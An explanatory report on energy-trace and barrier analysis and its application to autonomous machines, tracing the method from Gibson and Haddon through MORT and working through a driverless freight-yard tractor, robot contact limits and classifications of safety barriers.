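# Energy-trace and barrier analysis of activities carried out by autonomous systems

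## What energy-trace and barrier analysis is and where it came from

Energy-trace and barrier analysis (ETBA) is a method for finding the hazards in a piece of work. The analyst lists every energy source present, traces how each one could reach a person or something valuable, and assesses the barriers in between. The method grew out of the safety programme of the American nuclear laboratories in the 1970s. Engineers use it to assess designs before they are built and to investigate accidents. It suits any work in which something moves, burns, falls or carries a current. Autonomous machines are harder to analyse this way because they have no human operator at the controls, who used to be one of the barriers.

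Suppose a driverless tractor hauls loaded trailers between the entrance of a freight yard and a row of docks. A fence separates its lane from the walkway. A fitter props open a gate in the fence to bring tools through, and an hour later a worker steps through the gate to pick up a strap that has blown into the lane. The tractor comes round the corner on its usual route at its usual speed and hits the worker.

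The moving tractor is the *energy source*. Its energy is useful when it moves trailers, but any that goes into the worker's body is an *unwanted energy flow*, which is energy that escapes, goes somewhere unintended or arrives in an unintended amount. The worker is the *target*, which can be any person, object or environment that such a flow could harm. The fence and the rule that the gate stays shut are both *barriers*. A barrier is anything physical, technical, procedural or organisational that prevents, limits or diverts a harmful energy flow. A *hazard* is an energy source from which an unwanted flow could reach a target. The yard had this hazard before the fitter touched the gate and would still have it with the gate locked, because a fence can fall down and people can climb it. An *accident* happens when barriers are missing or inadequate and an unwanted flow reaches the target and harms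 it.

Nothing in the tractor broke, so an engineer who inspected it afterwards, part by part, could pass it as fit for service even though the hazard remained. The main attraction of starting the analysis from energy is that it can identify hazards like this one, which don't depend on a part failing.

An *autonomous system* is a machine or software system that chooses its own actions for some period without a person directing each one. A driver in the tractor's cab would have acted as a barrier, though no drawing of the yard records this. Drivers notice an open gate and slow down before any rule tells them to. They also brake, steer away, and sound the horn so that the person in front jumps clear. For decades, accident investigators have asked whether anyone could have diverted the energy and whether the person in its path could have got out of the way. On a yard with drivers, the answer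 often depends on the driver, even if nobody wrote that down. Without a driver, sensors, software or a remote supervisor must take over this work. Each then belongs on the analyst's list of barriers, and each can fail in its own ways. Removing the driver also means that nobody in the cab can be hurt.

### Injury as an exchange of energy

Sklet (2006), in *Safety barriers*, points out that people have put up barriers against enemies and natural hazards since the beginning of human history, and links the modern concept to an accident model called the energy model. The idea that barriers mostly stop one kind of thing, energy, is much more recent and came from research on injury.

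According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), John E. Gordon suggested in 1949 that injuries behave like diseases, with epidemics, seasons and long-term trends. Every infectious disease has an agent, the germ without which nobody falls ill. Gordon treated objects, such as a loose board or a glass-panelled door, as the agents of injury. William Haddon, a physician who later ran the US agency for highway safety, thought this was plainly wrong, since people also get hurt where there is no board or door. Haddon's *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980) credits James J. Gibson, an experimental psychologist at Cornell University, with first identifying the agent correctly. In 1961 (1959 according to the CDC), Gibson argued that only an exchange of energy can injure a living thing, and that the energy is always mechanical, thermal, radiant,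 chemical or electrical. Gibson wrote that if the sources of injury are sorted by form of energy, the analysis can be "exhaustive and conceptually clear".

ETBA depends on that claim of exhaustiveness. An analyst can't list every object that might hurt somebody in a freight yard, but can work through all five headings and then have at least some reason to think the analysis hasn't missed a whole class of harm.

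Haddon reports reaching essentially the same view three months after Gibson, without having heard or read Gibson's paper. Haddon's version was a little wider. It included agents that interfere with the body's normal exchange of energy, such as water in drowning and carbon monoxide, and it treated frostbite as an injury from the absence of heat. Haddon also distinguished the energy from whatever carries it, which he called the "vehicle". A power line is a vehicle of electricity, and a moving object is a vehicle of mechanical energy. Confusing the energy with its vehicle is like confusing the malaria parasite with the mosquito. The distinction matters in practice because many preventive measures have to act on the vehicle. In the yard, the agent is the energy of motion, and the tractor is its vehicle.

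The energy view also changed what researchers looked for. Most earlier work had looked for shortcomings in the people involved. Hugh De Haven, to whom Haddon traces much of modern injury control, published a study in 1942 of people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. De Haven's research showed that a healthy body can withstand violent loads if they are very brief, and that most of the people dying inside crashed vehicles would have lived had the vehicles been built to protect them. On this view, injury depends on how much energy reaches the body and how fast. In *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, Runyan and Baker describe how Haddon developed this view into a programme of prevention in two papers, published in 1970 and 1973. The second paper set out ten strategies for countermeasures, most of which change the surroundings and require no action from the person at risk.

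### MORT, and the separate sheet

The idea reached industrial safety through W. G. Johnson, who had recently retired as general manager of the US National Safety Council when the federal nuclear programme paid for a study of what an ideal safety system would look like. The study produced the Management Oversight and Risk Tree, or MORT, and a first text came out in 1971. Johnson and three employees of the Aerojet Nuclear Company then tried the system for two years at the national reactor testing station in Idaho. The second version was the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's 459-page *The management oversight and risk tree* (1973). The nuclear programme already had an exemplary safety record, and Johnson aimed to improve on it tenfold.

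Knox and Eicher (1992), in *MORT User's Manual*, explain how the tree works. It borrows the form of a fault tree, a diagram that reasons backwards from a bad event to the causes that could have combined to produce it. The box at the top holds the losses. Below it the diagram divides into three branches:

- S, the specific control factors, covers what went wrong in this accident.
- M, the management system factors, covers what was inadequate in the organisation behind it.
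- R, the assumed risks, holds only risks that the proper level of management had analysed and accepted.

A risk that nobody analysed cannot go under R, so a manager cannot claim afterwards that the company had knowingly accepted it. The diagram has more than 1,500 elements, each in effect a question. The investigator treats every box as blue at the start, colours it green if the answer is adequate and red if it is "less than adequate", crosses out any that do not apply, and leaves blue any that the evidence cannot settle.

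The energy view is in the S branch. The box for the accident has boxes under it for the harmful energy flow, the barriers and controls, the vulnerable people or objects, and the events that led up to the accident. The questions about diverting the energy and about evasive action, which the driver used to answer, come from this branch. Knox and Eicher advise that the investigator will usually need to trace the unwanted energy "meticulously on a separate sheet" and then go through the possible barriers one at a time, which is the procedure called ETBA.

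Applying these questions to a driverless vehicle extends MORT beyond what its designers had in mind. Knox and Eicher's definition of a system requires people, whom they call "the prime intelligence factor that initiates the system". The boxes for energy, barrier and target apply easily to a machine that makes its own choices, but it is less clear that the boxes about supervision and human error do.

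The System Safety Development Center opened in Idaho in August 1974 as a training centre for MORT, and it issued several dozen guides. One of them, *Barrier analysis*, reduces the subject to three factors: the energy or environmental condition present, the target, and the barriers and controls that are in place "or should be in place" to keep the two apart. The quoted words matter in practice because an analyst who lists only the barriers that exist will record the fence and the gate rule, and will never ask why opening the gate did not stop the tractor.

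The NRI Foundation (Noordwijk Risk Initiative) now publishes the MORT material. It notes that the tree began as a graphical index to the 1973 text, and that the manual condensed some 450 pages into a 42-page question set. The question set was supposed to accompany the long text, but in practice people use the chart and the manual without the text. The foundation regards ETBA as integral to MORT but also as a method that can stand alone. *Barrier Analysis Analysed in MORT Perspective* (Kingston, Nertney and colleagues, 2004) likewise discusses ETBA and MORT's own barrier analysis as two related methods. The current manual, *NRI MORT User's Manual* (Kingston, Koornneef and colleagues, 2009), began as a project with the Royal Dutch Navy to translate the question set into Dutch. Those involved kept having to work out what the English meant, and after two years of argument between two teams, they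 had revised both the questions and the tree.

*Hazard Analysis* (2011), in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, describes the literature on how well MORT works as sparse. Johnson reported more thorough investigations after MORT was introduced, which is encouraging, but he invented the method. Studies in Finnish industry found that MORT takes a lot of time, needs experts, and has no means of setting priorities. ETBA on its own is much quicker, but it also lacks a way to set priorities. A list of energies and barriers does not show which gap to close first, so an analyst has to bring in some estimate of risk from outside.

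### What counts as an "incident"

Sources agree fairly well on what "accident" means, but not on "incident". Knox and Eicher define an incident as an inadequacy or failure of a barrier or control that has no consequence. *Energy Trace and Barrier Analysis*, a later chapter in the textbook *System Safety for the 21st Century*, calls any unwanted flow of energy an incident, and an accident when it does harm. The chapter attributes this usage to MORT, although Knox and Eicher's manual defines the word differently. So does Johnson (1975) in *Accident/Incident Investigation Manual*, where an incident resembles an accident but involves no injury or damage.

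If the yard gate stands open for a whole shift and nobody walks through, that is an incident by the 1992 definition but not by the textbook's, because the tractor stayed in its lane and no energy left its intended path. The collision is an accident by every definition, and by the textbook's it is also an incident. Knox and Eicher are not perfectly consistent either. In their tree, the box for inadequate barriers, directly beneath the accident, is labeled "Incident". The U.S. Department of Energy's *Causal Analysis* (2024) gives the term a fourth meaning, an undesirable change in a facility or its people that passes a set threshold of significance.

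"Incident" here has its 1992 meaning: a barrier or control was inadequate or failed, and no harm followed. "Unwanted energy flow" is a separate term that applies whether or not anyone is hurt. This definition of "incident" suits autonomous machines because they can run for months past an open gate before anyone stands behind it, and a site that records only unwanted energy flows would have no record of the open gate from those months.

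### Where the method fits in a safety programme

System Safety for the 21st Century recommends using ETBA early in a project, as an aid to the preliminary hazard list, which is a first inventory of what could do harm, and to the preliminary hazard analysis, which works out causes and possible controls for the listed hazards while the design is still cheap to change. ETBA can help again with the analysis of subsystems and of the whole system, and it may also help with the operating hazard analysis, which covers the tasks people carry out in running and maintaining the system. That analysis would include the fitter who propped the gate open, whom a study of the vehicle's design would probably miss. The chapter describes the method as particularly well suited to facilities, meaning fixed sites with a layout.

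Its main inputs are project plans and drawings. For the yard, these are the site plan with lanes, fences, gates and walkways, the tractor's mass, speeds and braking distances, and the written procedures for loading, cleaning and repair. A driverless tractor also needs documents that describe what its sensors can detect and in what weather, where and when the software may drive, and what the vehicle does when it cannot operate normally. The analyst needs these to judge whatever replaced the driver.

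After an accident, the analyst works in reverse, starting with the harm and tracing the energy back. Johnson's investigation manual lists a "meticulous energy trace" among the ways to establish what happened, alongside event-and-cause charts and change analysis, which compares the situation with an earlier one that went well. The analyst also uses different documents: chronologies, photographs, witness statements and, for an autonomous machine, its logs.

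In an exercise from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2018), a team applied ETBA to the March 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. In one two-hour conference call, they traced a chain of seven unwanted transfers of energy, from the overfilling of a distillation tower to the flying wreckage of the trailers in which people died, and identified twelve barriers and controls. The work was this fast partly because official investigators had already established the chronology in detail. The team expected a full MORT analysis to reveal several missing barriers that the quick trace had not, and they relied on MORT rather than ETBA to find the underlying causes in management.

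The method is still in official use. The Department of Energy's 2024 standard describes barrier analysis as one of four common techniques for finding causes. According to the standard, it is most useful for structured processes, where someone placed the barriers deliberately and defined what each was meant to prevent, though it may also be useful for more fluid work. Work in a fenced yard with marked lanes is structured in this way, but driving on a public road mostly is not, because pedestrians there depend heavily on their own attention and the driver's to avoid being hit.

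## Energy as the cause of harm, and how it is traced

ETBA assumes that harm occurs when energy reaches a target in an amount or form that the target cannot tolerate. People take in energy from sunlight, hot tea and handshakes without harm because their bodies can tolerate it. For any hazard, the analyst therefore needs to know how much energy could reach the target and how much the target can tolerate, which is usually much harder to find out.

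### The forms energy takes

Gibson's five headings are a little coarse for practical work. A moving trailer, a raised container and a tyre at full pressure all hold mechanical energy, but the trailer's brakes do nothing about the container or the tyre. Analysts therefore tend to work from a longer list, something like this one for the freight yard:

| Form of energy | Where it occurs in the yard | What sets the amount |
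|---|---|---|
| Motion (kinetic) | Tractor and trailer, swinging doors, fans | Mass and speed |
| Height (gravitational) | Raised container, trailer on a slope, person on a ladder | Mass and height |
| Pressure and tension | Air brakes, tyres, hydraulic lines, tight straps | Pressure and volume, or stiffness and stretch |
| Electrical | Traction battery, charger, overhead line | Voltage, current and time |
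| Heat | Brakes, motor casing, battery fire | Temperature, area and time |
| Chemical | Battery contents, fuel, cargo | Quantity and reactivity |
| Radiation | Laser scanner, welding arc, sun | Power, wavelength and time |
| Sound and vibration | Horns, alarms, engines | Level and time |

Taking the driver out of the tractor adds hardly anything to this list except the laser scanner.

Kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is mass in kilograms and v is speed in metres per second. If a tractor and its loaded trailer weigh 30 tonnes and travel at 5 metres per second, about the pace of a good runner, they carry ½ × 30,000 × 5², or 375,000 joules. Doubling the total mass would double the energy, but doubling the speed would quadruple it.

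An object's gravitational energy in joules is mgh, where m is its mass in kilograms, g is 9.8 and h is the height in metres through which it could fall. A 25-tonne container held 2 metres off the ground stores 490,000 joules, more than the moving tractor has. Because the container is still, an analyst who looks for movement will miss this energy.

### Why the total is a poor guide to injury

The same amount of energy can be harmless or fatal, depending on how quickly it reaches the body and where. A 75 kg person who walks down a three-metre staircase loses about 2,200 joules of potential energy without injury, but someone of the same weight who falls that height head first loses the same amount and may die. According to *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026), the severity of a robot's contact with a person depends on the size of the load, how fast it builds up, how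 long it lasts, the shape of the contact, the part of the body, and whether the person can recoil.

Recoil matters more than one might expect. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, work through a collision between a moving mass M and a mass m that is at rest but free to move. The moving mass slows, the other speeds up, and at the moment of greatest compression they travel at the same speed. Momentum fixes that speed, and the energy available to squash whatever lies between them is

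½ × [Mm / (M + m)] × v²

When M is far larger than m, the term in brackets is close to m, and the heavier mass barely affects the result. Zanella and colleagues consider robot arms, but this part of the calculation holds for any collision. When the loaded tractor hits a standing worker of 75 kg, only about 935 of its 375,000 joules can go into the first blow. An empty tractor and trailer weighing 10 tonnes would deliver about 930 joules at the same speed. Unloading the trailer removes two-thirds of the energy but barely changes that blow, whereas halving the loaded tractor's speed cuts it to about 234 joules.

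All this assumes the worker can be thrown clear. If the worker has their back to the dock wall, the tractor can keep crushing them until its brakes or the wall have absorbed the rest of the 375,000 joules. A worksheet that gives only the tractor's mass and speed would treat the two positions as the same hazard, so it should also record what is behind the worker.

### Contact limits for robots

Industry has worked most on tolerable energy for collaborative robot applications, where people and a robot share an unfenced space and may touch. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, with limits on force and pressure for each region of the body. According to Zanella and colleagues, the limits draw on a University of Mainz project that measured where pain begins in 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body, and on earlier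 German recommendations about minor injury. The tests used slow, steady pressure. For contacts shorter than half a second, the specification sets the limits at least twice as high, because tissue tolerates brief loads better, as De Haven's fall survivors had shown.

The specification turns a force limit into a speed limit by treating the flesh as a spring. A spring of stiffness k under a force F stores F²/2k joules. Setting that equal to the collision energy above and solving for v gives the highest speed at which the robot may make contact.

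Some numbers show how much the circumstances matter. *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) used a limit of 280 newtons for brief contact and an effective mass of 5.6 kg for a human arm. Suppose the robot has an effective mass of 15 kg and the tissue a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, both figures chosen here for illustration. The results are:

| Situation | Force limit | Highest speed | Robot's kinetic energy |
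|---|---|---|---|
| Brief knock, arm free to move | 280 N | 0.51 m/s | 1.9 J |
| Brief knock, arm trapped against a bench | 280 N | 0.26 m/s | 0.52 J |
| Sustained pressure, arm trapped | 140 N | 0.13 m/s | 0.13 J |

The tolerable energy varies by a factor of nearly fifteen across the rows, although the robot and the arm are the same in each. The specification is also weakest for the trapped arm. Zanella and colleagues point out that it accounts for trapping only by changing the force limit, not the recoil term. They recommend the stricter calculation used in the lower two rows. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper that shares the specification's name, sets out four interpretations of how to assess a fast contact with a trapped body part, so two competent assessors could follow the specification and disagree.

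IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that sharp edges usually reach the pressure limit first, while broad contacts, such as a padded arm, usually reach the force limit first. Where pressure is the constraint, halving the contact area halves the permitted speed. The specification also assigns each body part an effective mass, which can differ considerably from its anatomical mass. A thigh weighs about 10 kg but is assigned 75 kg, because a standing person cannot pull the leg away without moving the whole body.

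The robot's effective mass is also uncertain. The specification estimates it as half the mass of the moving parts plus the payload. According to Zanella and colleagues, this estimate is often too cautious, but in some postures the true effective mass is higher, so the calculated speed is too high. This is a problem for an autonomous robot, which may choose a posture that nobody assessed.

The contact limits now appear in two documents: the older specification, ISO (2016), and Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025, the February 2025 edition of ISO's main standard for robot installations. ISO (2025) states that the new edition incorporates "most of the requirements" of the older specification, and Zanella and colleagues report that the limits were carried over unchanged. The older specification remains in the catalogue as a published document due for revision.

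The rules around the numbers did change. Annex M is informative, meaning it offers guidance, but *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) found that the new edition makes it compulsory to measure forces and pressures during contact, which the 2011 edition did not. The instruction handbook must also state the limits, the contact areas and the effective masses. The standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", since only an application can be collaborative. That is sensible from an energy point of view, because a light, rounded arm is no longer harmless once somebody fits a blade to it.

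In Europe, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added the new edition in September to the harmonised standards under the Machinery Directive, so regulators presume that a manufacturer who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. A new regulation replaces the directive on 20 January 2027, and the Commission's current list of standards lapses the same day.

None of these figures applies to the yard tractor, which is not an industrial robot. The standard also assumes that the people nearby are working adults, and the Mainz measurements came from healthy adults. For a heavy vehicle, or a machine that works among children or frail people, the analyst has no comparable table and has to concentrate on keeping the energy away from anyone nearby.

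### Following the energy, step by step

The procedure is simple and has more than one name. NASA (1994), for instance, includes it in a toolbox for systems engineers as "energy flow/barrier analysis". The freight yard will illustrate it.

The analyst first goes through every heading in the table above and lists the amount and location of each energy. The list should include energy sources that belong to someone else, such as a visiting lorry or the power line over the gate. It should also cover the tractor when it is parked, charging or under repair, because the stored energy is still there. If a heading has no entry, the analyst writes "none" and a reason, so that a later reader can tell somebody considered it.

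The analyst then traces each transfer, which is any point where energy passes from one thing to another or changes form. In the tractor, chemical energy in the battery becomes current, the motor turns the current into motion, and the motion carries the vehicle to the gate and into the worker. Each transfer has its own controls: an isolating switch at the battery, a power cut-off at the motor, brakes and a speed limit on the vehicle, and a fence beside the lane. An analyst who leaves out a transfer, for example by writing only "tractor hits worker", will probably leave out its controls too.

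The trace should also continue past the collision. Knox and Eicher devote part of the MORT tree to what happens afterwards, including whether anyone prevented a second accident and whether rescuers considered the risk to themselves. A driver can switch off a yard tractor and climb down, but a first-aider kneeling in front of a driverless one needs another way to be certain that it won't set off again.

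The analyst then names the targets for each transfer. Knox and Eicher ask whether the person exposed had a role in operating the system, because people with and without a role may need different controls. A dock worker who couples trailers has a role, and the site can train that person. The worker who stepped through the gate for a strap had no role in the haulage. Targets also include the cargo, the building and the tractor itself.

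The analyst then identifies the barriers on each transfer, including those that should be there but are not. Some barriers, like the tractor's brakes, hold back the energy, while others, like the fence that keeps people away from the tractor, hold back the target. Knox and Eicher want the analyst to consider both kinds, but they don't insist on classifying each barrier correctly as long as none is left out. Barriers on paper may also differ from barriers in use. For example, the site plan of the yard shows the gate shut, but people may leave it open. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Accident and Operational Safety Analysis* (2012) places barrier analysis in the stage of a review that maps how people actually do the work.

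Judging whether each barrier is adequate takes the most skill, and a full account of it needs the measures of barrier quality described later. *Appendix F Barrier Analysis* covers basic questions such as whether the barrier worked, whether its design was adequate, whether anyone maintained it and inspected it before use, and whether the target could withstand the energy without it. It also covers why the unwanted energy was present at all, a question that is easy to forget when discussing barriers.

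Finally, the analyst recommends changes to design, operation or maintenance. If a control is impracticable, Knox and Eicher require a manager at the appropriate level to explicitly accept the remaining risk. Each recommendation then needs its own energy trace. A motor that closes the yard gate automatically would have stopped the worker, but it adds a moving mass that can trap a hand.

Organisations lay out the worksheet in different ways. The version below has the columns the procedure calls for, with three rows filled in for the imagined yard. The second-to-last column uses MORT's green, red and blue colour codes.

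| Energy | Transfer | Target | Barriers in place | Barriers missing | Judgement | Recommended change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, electrical | Live terminal to hand | Fitter repairing the tractor | Isolating switch with the fitter's own padlock | None found | Green | None |
| Tractor in motion, 375,000 J | Front of tractor to body | Worker in the lane | Fence; rule that the gate stays shut | Signal from open gate to tractor; lower speed at the corner | Red | Stop the tractor whenever the gate is open |
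| Battery, through the motor | Restart after a collision | First-aider | Stop button on the tractor | Indicator that the tractor cannot restart | Blue | Test the stop button and hold a rescue drill |

The sheet has no column for priority, which the analyst has to estimate separately.

### The Texas City exercise

In a two-hour exercise, the Joint Research Centre team traced 7 unwanted transfers and 12 controls and barriers at the refinery. The exercise is a useful check on how the procedure works with a real accident. The first transfer the team listed was too much raffinate, a flammable liquid, being pumped into the distillation tower.

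Overfilling the tower was a transfer of energy, even though nobody would have felt anything at the time. The liquid was fuel, so pumping in too much of it put chemical energy where it did not belong. If the team had started with the explosion, they would have missed the controls on filling, which were the first opportunity to prevent it.

The exercise was a demonstration, not a test of whether the official report by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) was complete. The team thought such a test would need a full-scale application, and they applied the questions of the MORT tree to only one of the seven transfers. Even that one raised points they could not settle immediately, including how the refinery verified that the unit was ready before start-up, though they thought further reading of the CSB report might settle them.

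The figure of 12 includes only the barriers that one team noticed in one short session. It can't be used to estimate how many they overlooked, or to tell whether a second team would have listed the same ones. The exercise does support the team's more modest conclusion that ETBA can quickly identify the direct causes of an accident and the controls that bear on them. The team also said that MORT draws on engineering and ergonomics but not on the wider social sciences. If anything, an energy trace draws on a narrower range of disciplines than MORT does.

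### Harm that is hard to describe as energy

The energy was obvious at Texas City. Some other kinds of harm don't fit the premise well, and autonomous systems can cause several of them. The following cases are constructed examples, not published analyses.

Suppose the yard charges its tractors in a closed room, and a fire system floods the room with nitrogen. A fitter inside loses consciousness and dies from lack of oxygen. The nitrogen is not toxic and delivers no energy to the fitter. Haddon's wider definition of the agents of injury covers this case, as it does drowning. That seems physiologically right, since a body without oxygen can no longer release energy from its food. But an analyst who looks for energy that could strike the fitter will miss this hazard. The analyst is most likely to catch it when filling in the row for pressure, where the nitrogen cylinders belong because they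 could burst. An analyst who traces where the gas would go may notice that it fills the room.

Chemical energy is already on the list, but the amount of it has very little to do with how much harm a poison does. A gram of sugar yields about 17,000 joules when the body uses it, roughly eighteen times the energy of the tractor's first blow. A far smaller quantity of a strong poison can kill by interfering with how cells or nerves work. The heading "chemical" is still useful because it will prompt the analyst to write down the toxic smoke from a battery fire. The energy column should then hold a dose or a concentration, because a figure in joules would be meaningless.

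A failure to act is harder to fit into an energy trace. For example, an elderly man might fall at home and lie on the floor overnight because his assistance robot did not call for help as it was supposed to. The fall is a clear energy transfer of around 550 joules, but the robot did not cause it. The later harm comes from hours of heat loss to a cold floor and pressure on the same patch of skin, and an analyst can trace both. In that trace, the robot is a barrier that failed. MORT has boxes for this kind of failure, since Knox and Eicher ask whether somebody notified the medical services in time.

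Whether an analyst using ETBA finds this hazard depends on where they start. It is better to start with everything in the home that could hurt the man, because the robot then appears in the analysis wherever he relies on it. An analyst who starts with the robot's own energy sources will list a battery, some motors and perhaps an arm, and will conclude that a small, slow robot is nearly harmless. Even the better starting point misses cases such as a stroke in his armchair, where no energy reaches him from outside but the robot's failure to call for help does just as much damage.

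A software agent that works only with data is the hardest case for energy tracing. Some of its errors lead to an energy flow. An agent that opens the wrong valve releases whatever is behind it, and the analyst can begin the trace there. An agent that deletes a patient's allergy record may cause a nurse to give the wrong drug, which is an indirect chemical route to harm. But an agent that pays a family's savings into a stranger's account, or publishes the address of someone in hiding, has done harm as soon as the data move. The electrical energy in the signal is tiny and would have been the same if the agent had acted correctly. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can analyze such cases directly because it looks for unsafe control actions and does not need to start from an energy flow.

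Defenders of MORT can reply that these examples fit the definition of an accident. Knox and Eicher define an accident as an unwanted flow of energy "or environmental condition" that has adverse consequences, and the System Safety Development Center's guide uses the same pair of terms. Air without oxygen, toxic smoke and a cold floor are all environmental conditions.

The reply works for those cases, but it makes the premise less specific. Gibson's forms of energy make a short and supposedly exhaustive list, and nobody has a comparable list of environmental conditions. If the phrase can mean any circumstance that hurts somebody, then the premise means only that harm comes from harmful things. No example could count against it, and it would not help the analyst decide where to look for hazards.

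A narrower reading keeps most of the benefit. It counts as an environmental condition only a measurable physical state of the surroundings that disturbs something the body needs: oxygen, warmth, water, clean air or normal pressure. That list is short enough to work through, and the analyst can give each entry a quantity, a path and a target on the worksheet, as with an energy. This reading covers the nitrogen, the smoke and the cold floor, but it is a proposal and does not come from Knox and Eicher.

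Energy tracing still does not cover the stroke or the stolen savings. The gap is more noticeable because MORT's own account of losses, as Knox and Eicher give it, includes lost production, bad publicity and low morale. A data leak can produce all of these without any cause that fits the energy branch. An analyst could extend the method by analogy, treating data as a flow with a source, a path, a target and barriers such as passwords and approvals. That may well be helpful, but data have no short list of forms and no equivalent of the joule, so the analyst loses the main reason for tracing energy. A strict ETBA of an agent that only handles data would list little beyond the current and heat in the servers, and a manager could easily mistake the nearly empty worksheet for evidence that the agent is safe.

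## What counts as a barrier, and how good it is

The fence, the brakes, the inspection rota, the training course and the manager's temperament can all make a freight yard safer, but a usable definition of a barrier has to leave some of them out. Sklet surveyed the literature of several industries and found no definition that they all accept.

The U.S. Department of Energy's 2012 handbook has one of the broadest definitions of a barrier, "anything used to control, prevent, or impede energy flows", and its examples include supervision, warning devices, and knowledge and skills as well as physical objects. Sklet prefers to count any measure, physical or not, that was planned to prevent, control or mitigate accidents and other undesired events. That definition doesn't mention energy, so it would cover an assistance robot's call for help after a person has a stroke. It also excludes anything not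 planned at least partly to reduce risk.

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, whose 2004 book Sklet draws on, calls a barrier preventive if it works before the event that starts an accident and protective if it works after. Sklet notes that the classification depends on which event the analyst picks. The tractor's emergency braking is protective if the accident starts when a worker steps into the lane, but preventive if it starts with the collision.

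This report defines a barrier as anything that prevents, limits or diverts a harmful energy flow. Like the Department's definition, this one focuses on energy, but it does not require a barrier to be planned, as Sklet's does. Nobody planned the driver's habit of slowing down at an open gate. An analyst who listed only planned barriers would leave that habit out, and so could not notice that the yard had lost it.

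Under Sklet's other test, a barrier must act directly on the course of the accident, and anything with only an indirect effect is a *risk influencing factor*. The tractor's brakes are a barrier, while the fitter's training in brake repair is a risk influencing factor because it affects how well the brakes work. The test is worth keeping because without it the list of barriers has no clear limit. Sklet found investigation reports that drew almost every organisational influence as a barrier.

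Risk influencing factors can still enter the analysis. In *Operational risk analysis*, Haugen, Seljelid and colleagues (2007) studied leaks on Norwegian offshore installations. They identified the events that can lead to a leak, the barriers that could stop each event, and the ways each barrier could fail. They gave every risk influencing factor a weight for its importance and a score for its condition on the installation, and used these to adjust industry-average probabilities. Poor training would therefore reduce a barrier's calculated reliability, though training would not itself be counted as a barrier.

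Sklet also separates a barrier's function from the system that performs it. The function is described with a verb and a noun, such as "stop tractor". The system here is the scanner, computer and brakes. Each is an element of the system and cannot stop the tractor alone.

### Control barriers and safety barriers

The U.S. Department of Energy (2006) divides barriers into control and safety barriers. A control barrier governs energy the work needs. The Department's examples include the insulation on an electrical cord, a stop sign and a work permit. A safety barrier stops or limits energy that has become unwanted. In the yard, the steering and the speed limiter are control barriers, and a concrete block that stops a runaway trailer is a safety barrier.

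The brakes are both, because they slow the tractor at every dock as part of the job and also stop it when somebody is in the way. Sklet describes the same overlap in an oil pipe, which has to carry the oil and also keep it from escaping. The classification therefore depends on the task an object is performing. An analyst should enter the brakes once for each task, because gentle stops at a dock are poor evidence of how the brakes will perform in an emergency stop with a full load on a wet surface.

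### Physical, technical, procedural and organisational barriers

A physical barrier, such as a fence, works by being in place, while a technical barrier has to act when the danger arises. A procedural barrier is a rule about how people carry out the work, and an organisational barrier is an arrangement such as supervision or a minimum crew. Sklet compares nine classifications, and only two of them distinguish physical from technical barriers. The distinction is essential for an autonomous machine because most of what replaces the driver is technical. Each of these technical barriers needs a sensor, a way of deciding and a means of acting, and it fails if any of the three fails.

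Hollnagel's classification, which Sklet also reports, shows more clearly what changes when the driver leaves. The first two columns below are Hollnagel's, and the other two apply them to the yard.

| Class | How it works | Example | Without a driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Physically blocks the way | Fence | Works as before |
| Functional | Sets a condition that must hold before the action can proceed | Interlock that holds the tractor while the gate is open | Needs a connection to the tractor's controls |
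| Symbolic | Somebody must interpret it and respond | Stop sign at a crossing | Software must recognise the sign or have it on a map |
| Incorporeal | Depends on what people know, with nothing present on the spot | Custom of giving way to people on foot | A designer must build the custom into the software |

A symbolic barrier may fail if an autonomous system doesn't interpret it as a person would. If a fitter closes a lane with a traffic cone, a driver understands that the whole lane is shut, but a tractor whose software treats the cone as a small obstacle may steer around it and carry on towards the fitter.

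Procedural barriers are considered weak for people too. In *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, Baker and Haddon (1974) preferred "passive" protection, which works without the protected person's cooperation. They cited evidence that a seat belt warning light and buzzer in 1972 cars had no substantial effect on belt use. The 1974 models had a functional barrier, a lock that kept the car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Even so, only about half the drivers wore them, compared with a quarter in cars without the lock.

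Engineers use "passive" differently, for a barrier that doesn't have to act at all. An airbag is passive to Baker and Haddon, because the occupant does nothing, but active to an engineer, because it has to detect the crash and inflate. The same is true of a tractor's automatic emergency brake. Its advantage is that the person on foot doesn't have to do anything, but unlike a fence, it depends on a sensor, computer and brake all working.

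### Haddon's ten strategies

Haddon's list of countermeasures is a good way to find missing barriers. The order below follows *Haddon's 10 Control Strategies*, and the examples are invented.

| Strategy | Example from an autonomous machine |
|---|---|
| 1. Don't create the hazard | Move two workstations together so that no robot has to drive between them |
| 2. Create less of it | Limit the weight of the parcel a delivery drone may carry |
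| 3. Prevent its release | Fit a robot arm with brakes that clamp when the power fails, so it cannot drop |
| 4. Change how fast or how widely it is released | Give the drone a parachute |
| 5. Separate it from the target in time or space | Run an orchard sprayer at night, after the pickers have left |
| 6. Put a material barrier between them | Fence in the robot arm |
| 7. Change the relevant qualities of the hazard | Round off the edges of the robot's gripper |
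| 8. Make the target more resistant | Strengthen the rack legs that a warehouse robot may bump |
| 9. Begin to counter damage already done | Have a driverless car call an ambulance after a crash |
| 10. Stabilise, repair and rehabilitate the target | Provide surgery and therapy for a hand that a robot has crushed |

The boundaries between the strategies aren't sharp. When Queensland Health applied the list to falls among older people, it put medication organisers under separation in time or space, although they don't fit that category well. The list is more useful for prompting ideas about barriers than for classifying them.

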